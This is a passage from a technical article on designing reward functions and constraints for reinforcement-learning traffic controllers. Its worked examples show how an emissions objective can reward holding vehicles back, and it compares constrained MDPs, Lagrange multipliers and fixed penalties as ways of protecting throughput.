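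A study can avoid these problems by measuring the total CO2 from a fixed list of scheduled vehicles until all of them have finished their trips. Dividing that total by the number of scheduled vehicles is harmless because no policy can change that number.

### Slow driving that a vehicle count misses

Throughput has a blind spot even when the counting is perfect. Below saturation, nearly every car that arrives eventually gets through, however slowly it travels. If a controller adds a delay $\Delta t$ to every trip and cars arrive at a rate $q$, the count falls by

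$$\Delta N = q\,\Delta t.$$

At 1,000 vehicles an hour, delaying each vehicle by 20 seconds lowers the first hour's count by 1,000 × 20 / 3,600 ≈ 5.6, because the vehicles that would have left in the last 20 seconds leave in the next hour instead. The second hour gains those 5.6 vehicles and loses another 5.6 at its end, so its count is back at 1,000. If the analyst discards a warm-up period before counting, the loss may not appear.

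If a controller delays each of 1,000 vehicles per hour by 20 seconds, drivers lose a total of about 5.6 hours for every hour it runs. Even a five-minute delay per trip would cause only a one-time drop of 83 in the number of vehicles that finish their trips. In an eight-minute episode that starts with an empty road, a 20-second delay lowers that number by 5.6 out of 139, or 4%. The vehicle count therefore exaggerates the loss in a short episode and hides it in a long one.

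Slow driving therefore needs its own limit, on travel time or delay. Waiting time is a poor measure for eco-driving because SUMO counts a vehicle as waiting only while its speed is at or below 0.1 m/s. A car that covers the last 200 m before a signal at 5 m/s takes 40 seconds, twice as long as at 10 m/s, but its recorded waiting time is zero. Since eco-driving replaces stops with slow approaches, waiting time will usually fall even if trips take longer. SUMO's "timeLoss" is a better measure because it includes all time lost by driving below the ideal speed. Adding the delay before departure accounts for cars that couldn't enter the road.

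A practical drawback of using travel time in training is that it isn't known until the trip ends. Current speed is available immediately, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Projected Attainable Speed Space* that 30 km/h may be close to the best possible speed in a jam and far below it on an open road. They propose a measure based on unused speed, $A_t = v_{\text{opt},t} - v_t$, where $v_{\text{opt},t}$ is the average speed the car could reach by catching up with the vehicle ahead, given the gap, both speeds and the speed limit. $A_t$ is therefore large for a car that crawls with open road ahead and small for one in a dense queue.

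That is close to the definition of holding, so the measure could help detect it. In driving-simulator data from ten lane changes, the time-averaged measure explained about 91% of the variation in travel time. But Zhao and colleagues had tuned two of its coefficients to maximise this agreement, and they tested no traffic signals. Their formula treats a stationary obstacle as a leading vehicle with zero speed, and it could presumably treat a red light the same way.

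### Starved side streets

An intersection's total throughput can also stay constant while one group of drivers loses heavily. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour want to use a main road and 100 want to cross it from a side street. Under the status quo, 900 cars get through on the main road and all 100 get through from the side street. A learned signal gives the main road more green time, and the numbers become 980 and 20. Total throughput is 1,000 in both cases, so a constraint on the total is satisfied, but 80% fewer cars get through from the side street.

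The swap works because cars were already queued on the main road. Below saturation, the 80 missing cars would lower the total by 8%, which is easy to notice. Losses on a very quiet side street can still go unnoticed at any level of demand, since 15 missing cars in 1,000 look much like random variation. Counting each movement separately reveals the loss in both cases.

Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, define fairness between movements in two ways. *Throughput-based fairness* gives each direction a weight $\phi$ and compares the weighted counts:

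$$\left|\frac{T_{NS}}{\phi_{NS}} - \frac{T_{WE}}{\phi_{WE}}\right|,$$

where $T$ is the number of vehicles served on the north–south or west–east road. The comparison covers only periods when both roads have traffic, because an empty street would otherwise look neglected. With weights of 9 for the main road and 1 for the side street, the status quo above scores |900/9 − 100/1| = 0 and the learned signal scores |980/9 − 20/1| ≈ 89. The weights decide what counts as fair, and somebody has to choose them. Raeis and Leon-Garcia based theirs on average arrivals.

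*Delay-based fairness* ignores direction and looks for individual drivers with very long waits. One indicator is the 95th percentile, the waiting time that only 5% of drivers exceed. Another is Jain's index, which comes from research on computer networks:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{N\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

Here $w_n$ is the waiting time of driver $n$ and $N$ is the number of drivers. The index is 1 when everyone waits equally long and $1/N$ when one driver does all the waiting. If nine drivers wait 10 seconds and one waits 300, the average is 39 seconds and $J$ is 0.17. If all ten wait 300 seconds, $J$ is 1. Raeis and Leon-Garcia caution that a high index isn't always desirable, and it is meaningful only alongside a measure of average delay or throughput.

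They also built delay-based fairness into a reward. The controller's total penalty for a driver who waits $w$ seconds is $w + \alpha w^2$. A 300-second wait is penalized 30 times as much as a 10-second wait when $\alpha = 0$, and about 860 times as much when $\alpha = 2$. The penalty builds up while the driver waits, so a car that never gets through still adds to it.

In SUMO simulations of one intersection, the controller with $\alpha = 2$ had a lower 95th percentile wait and a lower maximum wait than the one with $\alpha = 0$. An older rule-based controller let more main-road drivers through without waiting, but it left some side-road drivers waiting far longer. In a separate test of throughput-based fairness, the side road had periodic surges of traffic. These surges disrupted main-road flow under two conventional controllers, while the fairness-trained controller kept it steady and reduced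 average waits on both roads. The experiments covered a signal with just two phases, so they don't show how the rewards would perform with separate turning movements or several intersections.

### Linked intersections

When signals send traffic to one another, the choice of reward can matter more than whether the signals use learning. In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues trained a separate controller for each signal in a simulated part of Ingolstadt, Germany. They tried 11 rewards and compared the resulting controllers with MOVA, a commercial British system that adjusts green times to traffic without learning. Since the original traffic didn't fill the network, they repeated the test with about 50% more cars. The table gives the mean waiting time per vehicle over 20 runs for some of the rewards.

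| Controller | Original traffic | 50% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: low product of longest wait and queue length | 41 s | 118 s |
| Reward: low total waiting time | 34 s | 186 s |
| MOVA | 163 s | 220 s |
| Reward: short queues | 67 s | 320 s |
| Reward: low pressure (density upstream minus density downstream) | 275 s | 652 s |
| Reward: high average speed | 1,282 s | 1,380 s |

The queue reward did much better than MOVA in the original traffic but worse in heavier traffic. Koohy and colleagues believe that a controller rewarded only for short queues favours the busiest direction and leaves cross traffic waiting, which would explain why adding the longest wait to the reward helped. They cite an earlier single-junction study by Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues in which average speed was the best reward, but in their own tests it led to waits of more than 20 minutes. One possible reason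 is that a controller can't separate its own effect on speed from that of the signal upstream.

These figures are waiting times, and the tables contain no vehicle counts, so they are only indirect evidence of a difference in throughput. The true gap is probably larger than it looks. Koohy and colleagues note that SUMO left unfinished trips out of their data, which can make a poor controller appear better than one that gets more cars through, so they limited the extra traffic to 50% as a compromise.

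Reporting several delay measures side by side doesn't show whether throughput fell. Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, compared learned controllers on six road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt, using average delay, trip time, waiting time and queue length. Any one of the four measures was enough to identify the better controller in all but one case, and that exception wasn't statistically significant, so reporting all four adds little. Their results table doesn't include the number of vehicles served, so it can't show whether the controller with the shortest delays also let every vehicle through.

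## Writing the task as a constrained Markov decision process

A designer can train a controller with a constraint on the simulator's count of vehicles that get through by writing the task as a constrained MDP. The standard theory comes from Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which includes a chapter on controlling a single queue.

### The definition

Let $e(s,a)$ be the CO2 emitted in one time step and $n(s,a)$ the number of vehicles that get through in it. For a required throughput $d$, the task is

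$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t e(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t n(s_t,a_t)\right]\ge d.$$

Work on safe reinforcement learning, such as that of Kushwaha and colleagues, usually sets upper limits on costs rather than lower limits on throughput. The two forms are interchangeable. If 1,000 vehicles are scheduled, requiring at least 980 to get through is the same as allowing an expected shortfall of at most 20.

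A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. If $d$ is higher than the intersection can serve, no policy is feasible, and better training won't help.

Textbook versions discount both sums, which distorts a vehicle count. With 1,000 vehicles an hour, ten-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a full hour gives a discounted count of about 270, so a limit of 980 would be impossible to meet. A limit of 98% of 270 could be met, but it would give little protection to traffic late in the hour. The last ten minutes contribute only 2.3% of the discounted count, so a controller could stop most of the traffic then and still comply. The examples below therefore use undiscounted counts.

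### A linear program for one stop line

For a problem with few states, linear programming finds the best policy. It searches over *occupancy measures* rather than directly over policies, where $x(s,a)$ is the share of time steps in which the system is in state $s$ and the controller takes action $a$. Average emissions per step, $\sum x(s,a)\,e(s,a)$, and average throughput, $\sum x(s,a)\,n(s,a)$, are then both linear in $x$.

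Not every set of shares is possible, because the system has to enter each state as often as it leaves it:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ after action $a'$. The shares must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Kushwaha and colleagues give a discounted version, which multiplies the right side by $\gamma$ and adds the term $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$, where $\rho$ is the distribution over starting states. That term vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

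In an invented example, a stop line has room for one car. In each ten-second step, a new driver arrives with probability one half, and a driver who finds the space taken goes elsewhere. When a car is waiting, the controller can release it, which emits 250 g of CO2, or hold it for another step, which emits 5 g. When the space is empty, the controller has no decision to make and emissions are zero.

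Write $g$ for the share of steps in which the controller releases a car, $h$ for the share in which it holds one, and $z$ for the share in which the space is empty. The space becomes empty after half of all releases, and half of all empty steps end with a new arrival, so balance requires $\tfrac12 g = \tfrac12 z$. The program is

$$\min\; 250g + 5h\quad\text{subject to}\quad z = g,\quad g+h+z = 1,\quad g \ge d,\quad g,h,z\ge 0.$$

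Substituting $h = 1-2g$ turns the emissions into $5 + 240g$. Without the limit, the best choice is $g = 0$, which means holding the same car forever. The stop line can serve at most $g = 0.5$, or 180 cars an hour, with emissions of 125 g per step. If the designer requires 98% of that throughput, then $d = 0.49$ and the solution is $g = 0.49$, $h = 0.02$ and $z = 0.49$, with emissions of 122.6 g per step.

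A car is waiting in 51% of steps and the controller holds it in 2% of all steps, so the policy is to hold a waiting car with probability 0.02/0.51, or about 4%. The optimal policy uses the whole permitted loss of throughput, as it will whenever losing a vehicle saves emissions.

### The multiplier as a price

Real traffic has far too many states for a table of shares. Most training methods rely instead on a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ on the constraint that training adjusts until the policy meets the limit. If $E(\pi)$ is the policy's expected emissions and $N(\pi)$ its expected throughput, the *Lagrangian* is

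$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = E(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(d - N(\pi)\bigr).$$

With $E$ in kilograms and $N$ in vehicles, $\lambda$ is a penalty in kg of CO2 per lost vehicle. For any fixed $\lambda$, minimising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP, because the penalty can be included in the reward.

The four-policy example shows what different prices do. Smoothing serves 1,000 vehicles with 215 kg of CO2, partial holding serves 980 with 210 kg, and holding serves 900 with 171 kg. The status quo, at 250 kg, loses to smoothing at every price. With $d = 980$, the Lagrangian takes these values:

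| Price per lost vehicle | Smoothing | Partial holding | Holding | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 215.0 | 210.0 | 171.0 | 171.0 |
| 0.25 kg | 210.0 | 210.0 | 191.0 | 191.0 |
| 0.44 kg | 206.2 | 210.0 | 206.2 | 206.2 |
| 0.60 kg | 203.0 | 210.0 | 219.0 | 203.0 |

Below 0.44 kg the cheapest policy is holding, and above it the cheapest is smoothing. Partial holding is never the cheapest.

If a controller may mix policies, raising the requirement from 980 to 981 vehicles raises the lowest achievable emissions by 0.44 kg, which equals the multiplier. At the one-car stop line the multiplier is 0.24 kg, because releasing one more car adds 250 g and removes two steps of idling at 5 g each. A multiplier of zero means the limit changes nothing, which would happen here if the designer asked for 900 vehicles or fewer.

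None of this measures what a lost trip is worth to the driver. At a carbon price of $200 a tonne, 0.44 kg of CO2 is worth about nine cents, and few people would accept a half-hour wait for that amount. The designer implicitly decides how much that wait matters by choosing $d$, which then determines $\lambda$.

### When the best price gives the true optimum

For a feasible policy, $d - N(\pi)$ is zero or negative, so the policy's Lagrangian is never higher than its emissions. The lowest value in each row of the table is therefore a lower bound on the emissions of any feasible policy. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that gives the highest lower bound, which here is 206.2 kg. The difference between that bound and the constrained optimum is the *duality gap*.

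If the controller has to pick one of the four policies and stay with it, the best feasible choice is partial holding at 210 kg, and the gap is 3.8 kg. If it can mix them, the gap disappears. Smoothing in 80% of hours and holding in 20% gives

$$0.8\times 1{,}000 + 0.2\times 900 = 980\ \text{vehicles},\qquad 0.8\times 215 + 0.2\times 171 = 206.2\ \text{kg}.$$

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this holds in general under two conditions. The reward and every constrained quantity must be bounded in each step, and some policy must satisfy every constraint with a margin (*Slater's condition*). The theorem allows policies to choose actions at random. The proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose emissions and throughput are the same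 weighted averages of theirs. The curve of lowest achievable emissions against required throughput therefore never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. At any chosen $d$, a straight line can then touch the curve without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the price.

Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* showed in the 1990s that the corresponding linear programs have no duality gap under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues extended the idea to continuous states and actions, such as speeds and accelerations.

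Slater's condition fails if a designer requires throughput no lower than the status quo when traffic is below saturation. The status quo already serves every vehicle that arrives, so no policy can exceed the requirement, and the theorem doesn't apply. In the four-policy example, the duality gap is still zero at $d = 1{,}000$ because finite linear programs don't need the condition, but every Lagrange multiplier from 0.44 kg upwards is equally correct. A training method that searches for the correct multiplier therefore has no single value to converge to. Allowing a shortfall of a few vehicles restores the condition.

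Neural networks add a further error because they can only approximate the ideal policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the network's action probabilities may be from the ideal ones and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and by 100 when it is 0.99. In a test on a grid with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the researchers made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share an action. The gap grew, and the coarsest policies never learned to reach the goal.

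They also concede that most networks in use are less flexible than the theorem assumes, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. If the optimal eco-driving policy is sometimes to drive on and sometimes to stop in the same situation, a single bell curve over accelerations can't represent it well. The curve's centre would lie between the two, so the car would crawl.

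### Why the best policy may randomise

An unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever the state is the same. Under a constraint, the optimal policy may have to vary its choice in the same state, because the ideal amount of holding can lie between never and always. This is why the stop-line policy holds a car 4% of the time.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states. The result covers finite problems in which every fixed policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar bound for discounted totals. A controller with a single throughput limit could in principle need to randomise in only one state.

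Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier isn't enough to find such a policy. At 0.44 kg, smoothing, holding and every mixture of the two score the same, so the multiplier doesn't identify the 80-to-20 mixture that solves the problem. At 0.43 kg, pure holding scores best, and at 0.45 kg, pure smoothing does.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a task with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer locations and as much of the rest as possible at a central one. It can stay at an outer location but not at the centre. Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability solves the task. If the designer instead gives each location a fixed weight, the agent either returns to the centre as often as it can or stays at one outer location forever. When all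 the weights are equal, every policy scores the same, including those that fail the task. No set of fixed weights singles out the solution, even though the duality gap is zero. The paper's method keeps changing the weights while the agent operates. The agent then switches between policies that each violate a constraint, and it meets the constraints only on average over the long run.

Randomness in traffic is more benign when it applies to vehicles instead of hours. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, simulated drivers crossing an area with seven regions. Flow through a region rises with vehicle density up to a critical point, then falls as congestion sets in. Each region had a fixed cost per visit, which was 0.8 for the central region and 1.0 to 1.6 for the others. Each of the seven destinations had its own MDP, in which the action was the choice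 of the next region.

Without a limit, the seven problems were independent. Each had a predictable best route, and a very high density built up in the central region. Chen and Ames then capped the total density there, which linked the seven problems because all drivers shared the same space. The overall cost rose 11.5%, from 71.05 to 79.21, and the optimal policy became random, with the central region exactly at its cap. With many drivers, a random policy means that a certain proportion take each route, so the density hardly varies.

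The 11.5% probably overstates how much the cap worsens performance. The cost of crossing a region didn't depend on how full it was, so the uncapped result leaves out the congestion the cap was meant to prevent.

### What an average limit allows

The 80/20 mixture beats partial holding by 3.8 kg and meets the 980-vehicle minimum on average, but in one hour out of five it serves only 900. A constrained MDP permits this because its constraint applies to the expected number of vehicles served.

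The difference can be even larger at the one-car stop line. A controller that holds a waiting car with 4% probability occasionally delays a driver by ten seconds. Another controller could release every car in 98% of hours and block the road completely in the other 2%. Both policies average 176.4 cars an hour and 122.6 g of CO2 per step. They have the same occupancy measure, so they are equivalent in the linear program.

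A designer who cares about the difference has to specify a stricter kind of limit:

| Limit | Requirement | 80/20 mixture | Partial holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean hourly count of at least 980 | Met | Met |
| Peak | At least 980 in every hour | Broken in one hour in five | Met |
| Probability | Under 980 in at most 5% of hours | Broken (20%) | Met |
| Risk measure | Mean of the worst 10% of hours at least 980 | Broken (900) | Met |

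A *peak constraint* restricts the worst hour. Under this limit, partial holding is again the best available choice, since mixing from hour to hour no longer helps. But an absolute peak limit is too strict when arrivals are random. If drivers arrive independently at an average of 1,000 an hour, the number varies with a standard deviation of about 32. Fewer than 980 arrive in roughly a quarter of all hours, and no controller can serve 980 drivers from those arrivals. The limit therefore has to be relative to what the status quo would serve under the same arrivals.

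A limit on the probability of failure fits into the standard framework with a small change to the state. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the usual method, which assigns a cost of 1 to a failure and 0 otherwise, so that the expected total cost is the probability of failing. For hourly throughput, the designer would add the time left in the hour and the number of vehicles served so far to the state, and apply the cost at the end of any hour in which too few vehicles were served. Limits on a risk measure, such as the mean of the worst tenth of hours, usually break the linear structure and need special algorithms.

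A *per-step constraint* must hold at every decision. Kushwaha and colleagues list examples such as a robot's torque and a car's distance from other vehicles, where one violation can do lasting damage. Throughput doesn't suit this form, because the light is red for much of the time and the correct count is then zero. A designer can instead forbid a controlled car from crawling at a green light with an open road ahead. The rule would need an exception for a car that can't reach the line before the light changes.

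A limit on average throughput across intersections also lets a policy concentrate the losses at a few of them. Suppose two intersections each serve 1,000 vehicles an hour, and serving 100 fewer cuts emissions by 44 kg at the first and 20 kg at the second. If their average must be at least 980, they can lose 40 vehicles an hour in total. The policy with the lowest emissions takes all 40 from the first intersection, where each lost vehicle saves more than twice as much. With 100 intersections, the same limit would allow two to shut down. A *per-scenario constraint* prevents this by applying the limit to each traffic scenario separately.

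### Three limits at every intersection

Jayawardana and colleagues use per-scenario constraints in their formulation of eco-driving for whole cities. Controlling all the vehicles in a network jointly is computationally out of reach, so they optimise each intersection separately and add limits to stop one intersection's gain from becoming its neighbour's loss. A scenario $\phi$ is one intersection under particular conditions, such as traffic flow and temperature. If $f$ is emissions, $\pi_\phi$ the policy for that scenario and $\pi^b_\phi$ status quo driving, the problem is

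$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[f(\pi_\phi,\phi)\bigr]$$

subject to, for every scenario $\phi$,

$$n(\pi_\phi,\phi)\ge n(\pi^b_\phi,\phi),\qquad m(\pi_\phi,\phi)\le\tau,\qquad w(\pi_\phi,\phi)\le w(\pi^b_\phi,\phi).$$

The objective averages emissions over scenarios, so a large saving at one intersection can make up for a small one elsewhere. None of the three limits lets a wide margin at one intersection offset a violation at another.

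The limit on the intersection's throughput, $n$, rules out cutting emissions by holding vehicles back. Jayawardana and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that a drop in throughput would create queues in the surrounding network.

The limit on $m$ addresses the opposite risk, that smoother driving may let through more vehicles than the next intersection has room for. Here $m$ is the average queue length at that intersection divided by the length of the lane, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. With $\tau = 0.8$, for example, the average queue on a 200 m lane could be 160 m long, or about 21 cars. Unlike the other two limits, this one isn't defined relative to the status quo. If the next intersection is already over the threshold under ordinary driving, an eco-driving policy may have no way to comply.

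The limit on $w$, the average waiting time per vehicle at the previous intersection, guards against slowdowns that spread backwards, like those in the two-signal corridor. It is weaker against creeping traffic if $w$ uses SUMO's definition of waiting.

Jayawardana and colleagues call the approach conservative and expect it to understate the possible benefit. It excludes any policy that slightly breaks a limit at one intersection, even if that policy helps the network as a whole.

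Travel time at the controlled intersection has no limit of its own. It appears in the objective for a single intersection, with a weight chosen in advance:

$$\min J = \sum_{i}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_i} E\bigl(a_i(t),v_i(t)\bigr) + \alpha T_i\right),$$

where $E$ is the emission rate at acceleration $a_i$ and speed $v_i$, and $T_i$ is vehicle $i$'s travel time. The same formulation requires each vehicle to cover a fixed distance, through the intersection and out the other side. On paper, then, a policy can't hold a car forever, only slow it down at a cost of $\alpha$ per unit of time. A simulation that ends after a few minutes gives no such assurance, which is one reason to count vehicles as well.

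A per-scenario limit still applies to an average, because the researchers average five runs of each scenario. If a policy held traffic at random in one run out of five, there would be a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that none of the five runs showed it. With about a million scenarios and three limits in each, giving every limit its own multiplier would require about three million multipliers, while using a single multiplier for the whole city would again allow trades between intersections. A later section describes how the study enforced its limits.

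### Limiting emissions instead

A designer could also constrain emissions and optimise delay or throughput. Han, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *A robust optimization approach for dynamic traffic signal control with emission considerations*, calculate signal timings that minimise delay or maximise throughput while keeping emissions within a set standard. Their method solves a traffic model by mathematical programming, without learning. It estimates emissions on each road from the number of vehicles there, and allows for error by requiring the timings to meet the standard in the worst case within a stated range. They modelled whole roads rather than short cells, partly to avoid the artificial traffic holding that cell-based programs allow.

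In a fixed situation, the two designs lead to the same set of trade-offs. In the four-policy example, requiring 980 vehicles gives minimum emissions of 206.2 kg, and limiting emissions to 206.2 kg gives a maximum of 980 vehicles, with the same mixture of policies. The trade-off rate becomes its reciprocal, changing from 0.44 kg per vehicle to about 2.3 vehicles per kg.

The two formulations can lead to different behaviour when demand changes. Suppose demand rises to 1,100 vehicles and each still emits 215 g under smoothing, for a total of 236.5 kg. Under a throughput constraint tied to demand, all 1,100 get through and emissions rise. Under an emission limit of 215 kg, the controller has to save 21.5 kg. If holding back a vehicle still saves 0.44 kg, the controller will hold back 49 vehicles to meet the limit. If smoothing alone can meet the limit, a controller that maximises throughput has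 no reason to hold any vehicles back.

If the measurement leaves out waiting cars, a controller can also easily meet an emission limit by keeping vehicles off the measured road. Throughput is therefore the better quantity to constrain when the controller is meant to cut emissions without harming traffic.

Other designs constrain delay or signal behaviour instead of throughput or emissions. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* describes earlier research on communication networks that maximised throughput subject to limits on delay. On roads, such limits would protect drivers from slow trips that a vehicle count misses. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) places three constraints on green times and skipped phases, called GreenTime, GreenSkip and PhaseSkip. Such constraints can stop a controller from holding a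 side street at red indefinitely, but they don't guarantee throughput, because a signal can give every approach a green light and still divide the green time badly.

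## Charging a fixed penalty for lost throughput

The commonest way to protect throughput is to charge the controller for losing it. The designer adds a cost for lost vehicles to the objective, chooses its weight before training, and then uses ordinary reinforcement learning. If $L(\pi)$ is the expected number of scheduled vehicles that a policy $\pi$ fails to serve, the controller minimises

$$E(\pi) + c\,L(\pi),$$

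where the *fixed penalty* $c$ is in kilograms of CO2 per lost vehicle. Apart from a constant, this is the Lagrangian from the previous section with a multiplier that never changes. Some designs charge for travel time instead, as Jayawardana and colleagues do with the term $\alpha T_i$ in their eco-driving objective.

### One weight at two intersections

In the four-policy example (intersection A), the penalty outweighs the CO2 saved by holding once the weight exceeds 0.44 kg per lost vehicle. That threshold is the CO2 saved per lost vehicle, (215 − 171)/100, so it depends on the intersection. At a second invented intersection, B, smoothing serves 1,000 vehicles with 300 kg of CO2 and holding serves 950 with 228 kg. Holding saves 72 kg but loses 50 vehicles, so the threshold is 1.44 kg.

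| Weight per lost vehicle | A: smoothing | A: holding | B: smoothing | B: holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 215 | **196** | 300 | **240.5** |
| 1 kg | **215** | 271 | 300 | **278** |
| 2 kg | **215** | 371 | **300** | 328 |

A designer who tunes the controller at A might choose a weight of 1 kg and see that it holds back no vehicles. With the same weight at B, the controller holds back 50 vehicles an hour. A weight of 2 kg prevents holding at both, but the designer can't know that without checking B, and a city has thousands of intersections whose thresholds change with the time of day.

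A penalty on travel time has the same problem, and its threshold also depends on how long the simulation runs. At A, each held car saves 440 g and waits 30 minutes on average, so a penalty above 0.24 g per second outweighs the saving. In a 500-second episode, the average wait is 250 seconds, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.76 g per second if each held car still saved 440 g.

Some evidence from outside traffic suggests that a single weight doesn't suit every setting. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) compares carbon weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 in a charging controller under different supplies of renewable power. No other weight consistently beat 5. A weight of 1 generally led to higher emissions than 5 when wind or mixed renewables had a low to medium share. A weight of 10 cut emissions further in some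 settings, but typically at the expense of user satisfaction or stable transformer loads.

### Policies that no weight can select

Suppose the requirement at A is 980 vehicles an hour, and the controller has to pick one of the four policies and keep to it. Partial holding is then the best choice, with 980 vehicles and 210 kg, but no fixed penalty makes the controller choose it. Its penalized total is $210 + 20c$, which is no more than the 215 for smoothing only if $c \le 0.25$, and no more than the $171 + 100c$ for holding only if $c \ge 0.49$. As $c$ rises, the policy with the lowest total switches from holding, which loses 100 vehicles, to smoothing, which loses none.

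Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this the first of three arguments against fixed penalties in deep learning. Their example minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$ (they treat any limit between 0 and 1), and the solution is $x = \pi/6$. But the penalised objective, $\cos x + c\sin x$ with penalty weight $c$, is concave, so its minimum always lies at an end of the interval. A weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which keeps $\sin x$ far below the limit and makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary.

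Convex problems are an exception, because their constrained optimum also minimises the penalised objective when the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier. In theory, the traffic control problem is convex if the controller can mix policies. But even with the correct weight of 0.44 kg, minimising the penalised objective doesn't single out the mixture that serves 980 vehicles.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed weights are slow to tune, because a weight has no natural starting value and each attempt takes a full training run. They needed seven runs to get a network with half its parameters at zero. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. Weights up to 1 gave at most 54%, and the next one up, 2.15, already gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for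 a multiplier that adjusts itself during training, 15 reached the target. The self-adjusting version had an accuracy of 84%, against 74% for the closest fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a weight that works. None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, where noisy scores would probably make the search even slower.

The last argument is about accountability, and it is fairly strong for traffic. If a city requires 1,000 vehicles an hour and an engineer lowers that to 900, anyone can see that the requirement is weaker. Lowering the penalty weight at A from 0.5 to 0.4 kg has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

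### Charging only for the shortfall

The critique by Ramirez and colleagues leaves out an older kind of penalty, which charges only for the amount by which a policy misses the limit:

$$E(\pi) + \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; d - N(\pi)\bigr).$$

With $d = 980$, the objective is 215 for smoothing, 210 for partial holding, and $171 + 80\kappa$ for holding. Any $\kappa$ above 0.49 now selects partial holding, which no value of $\kappa$ selected before. The objective no longer rewards serving more than 980 vehicles, so smoothing loses the advantage it had at high weights.

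Such a penalty is *exact* if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a theorem that, for policy updates, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. In practice $\kappa$ should be strictly larger. If the controller at A may mix policies and the penalty applies to the expected count, the constrained optimum is 206.2 kg and the multiplier is 0.44. At $\kappa = 0.44$, the penalised objective for pure holding is also $171 + 35.2 = 206.2$, so pure holding ties with the constrained optimum even though it breaks the limit.

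Eco-driving studies usually require throughput no lower than the status quo. Below saturation, no policy can exceed that level for long, so charging for lost vehicles is the same as charging for the shortfall. With a high enough weight, the simple penalty then gives the same solution as the constraint. The argument that a fixed penalty cannot reach some policies therefore matters little when no loss is allowed. It matters more when the designer allows some loss, or when vehicles gained at one intersection can offset losses at another.

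At A, a weight above 215 kg is certain to be high enough, because the penalty for losing one vehicle would then exceed smoothing's emissions for the whole hour. But a difference of one vehicle at the end of a run, which can easily be chance, would also change the score by more than 215 kg. Smoothing saves only 35 kg compared with the status quo, so the policy would learn mostly from noise in the vehicle count. With a weight of 2 kg, the same difference would change the score by only 2 kg.

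*Safe Value Functions* (2021) similarly recommends using the smallest sufficient penalty in control problems generally, because an arbitrarily large one can lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods need careful tuning, often to large values, and otherwise produce policies that are too cautious or keep violating the constraint.

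### What half an hour is worth

Fixed penalties still have several advantages. They work with standard training software and need no extra components. The objective also stays the same throughout a run, while methods that adjust the weight can oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result, and that a penalty is the more natural choice when a designer only wants to discourage something. A transport economist could go further and argue that society wants exactly this trade-off between carbon and time, provided that the weight reflects what each is worth.

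This can be worked out roughly. Assume that drivers value their time at $20 an hour, so a 30-minute wait costs a driver $10. The carbon price could come from a market such as the EU's emissions trading system, whose allowance prices Bruegel's *ETS Tracker* follows. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, as three assumed prices show:

| Carbon price per tonne | Value of 0.44 kg | Value of 1.44 kg | CO2 worth as much as the wait |
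|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 cents | 7 cents | 200 kg |
| $200 | 9 cents | 29 cents | 50 kg |
| $1,000 | 44 cents | $1.44 | 10 kg |

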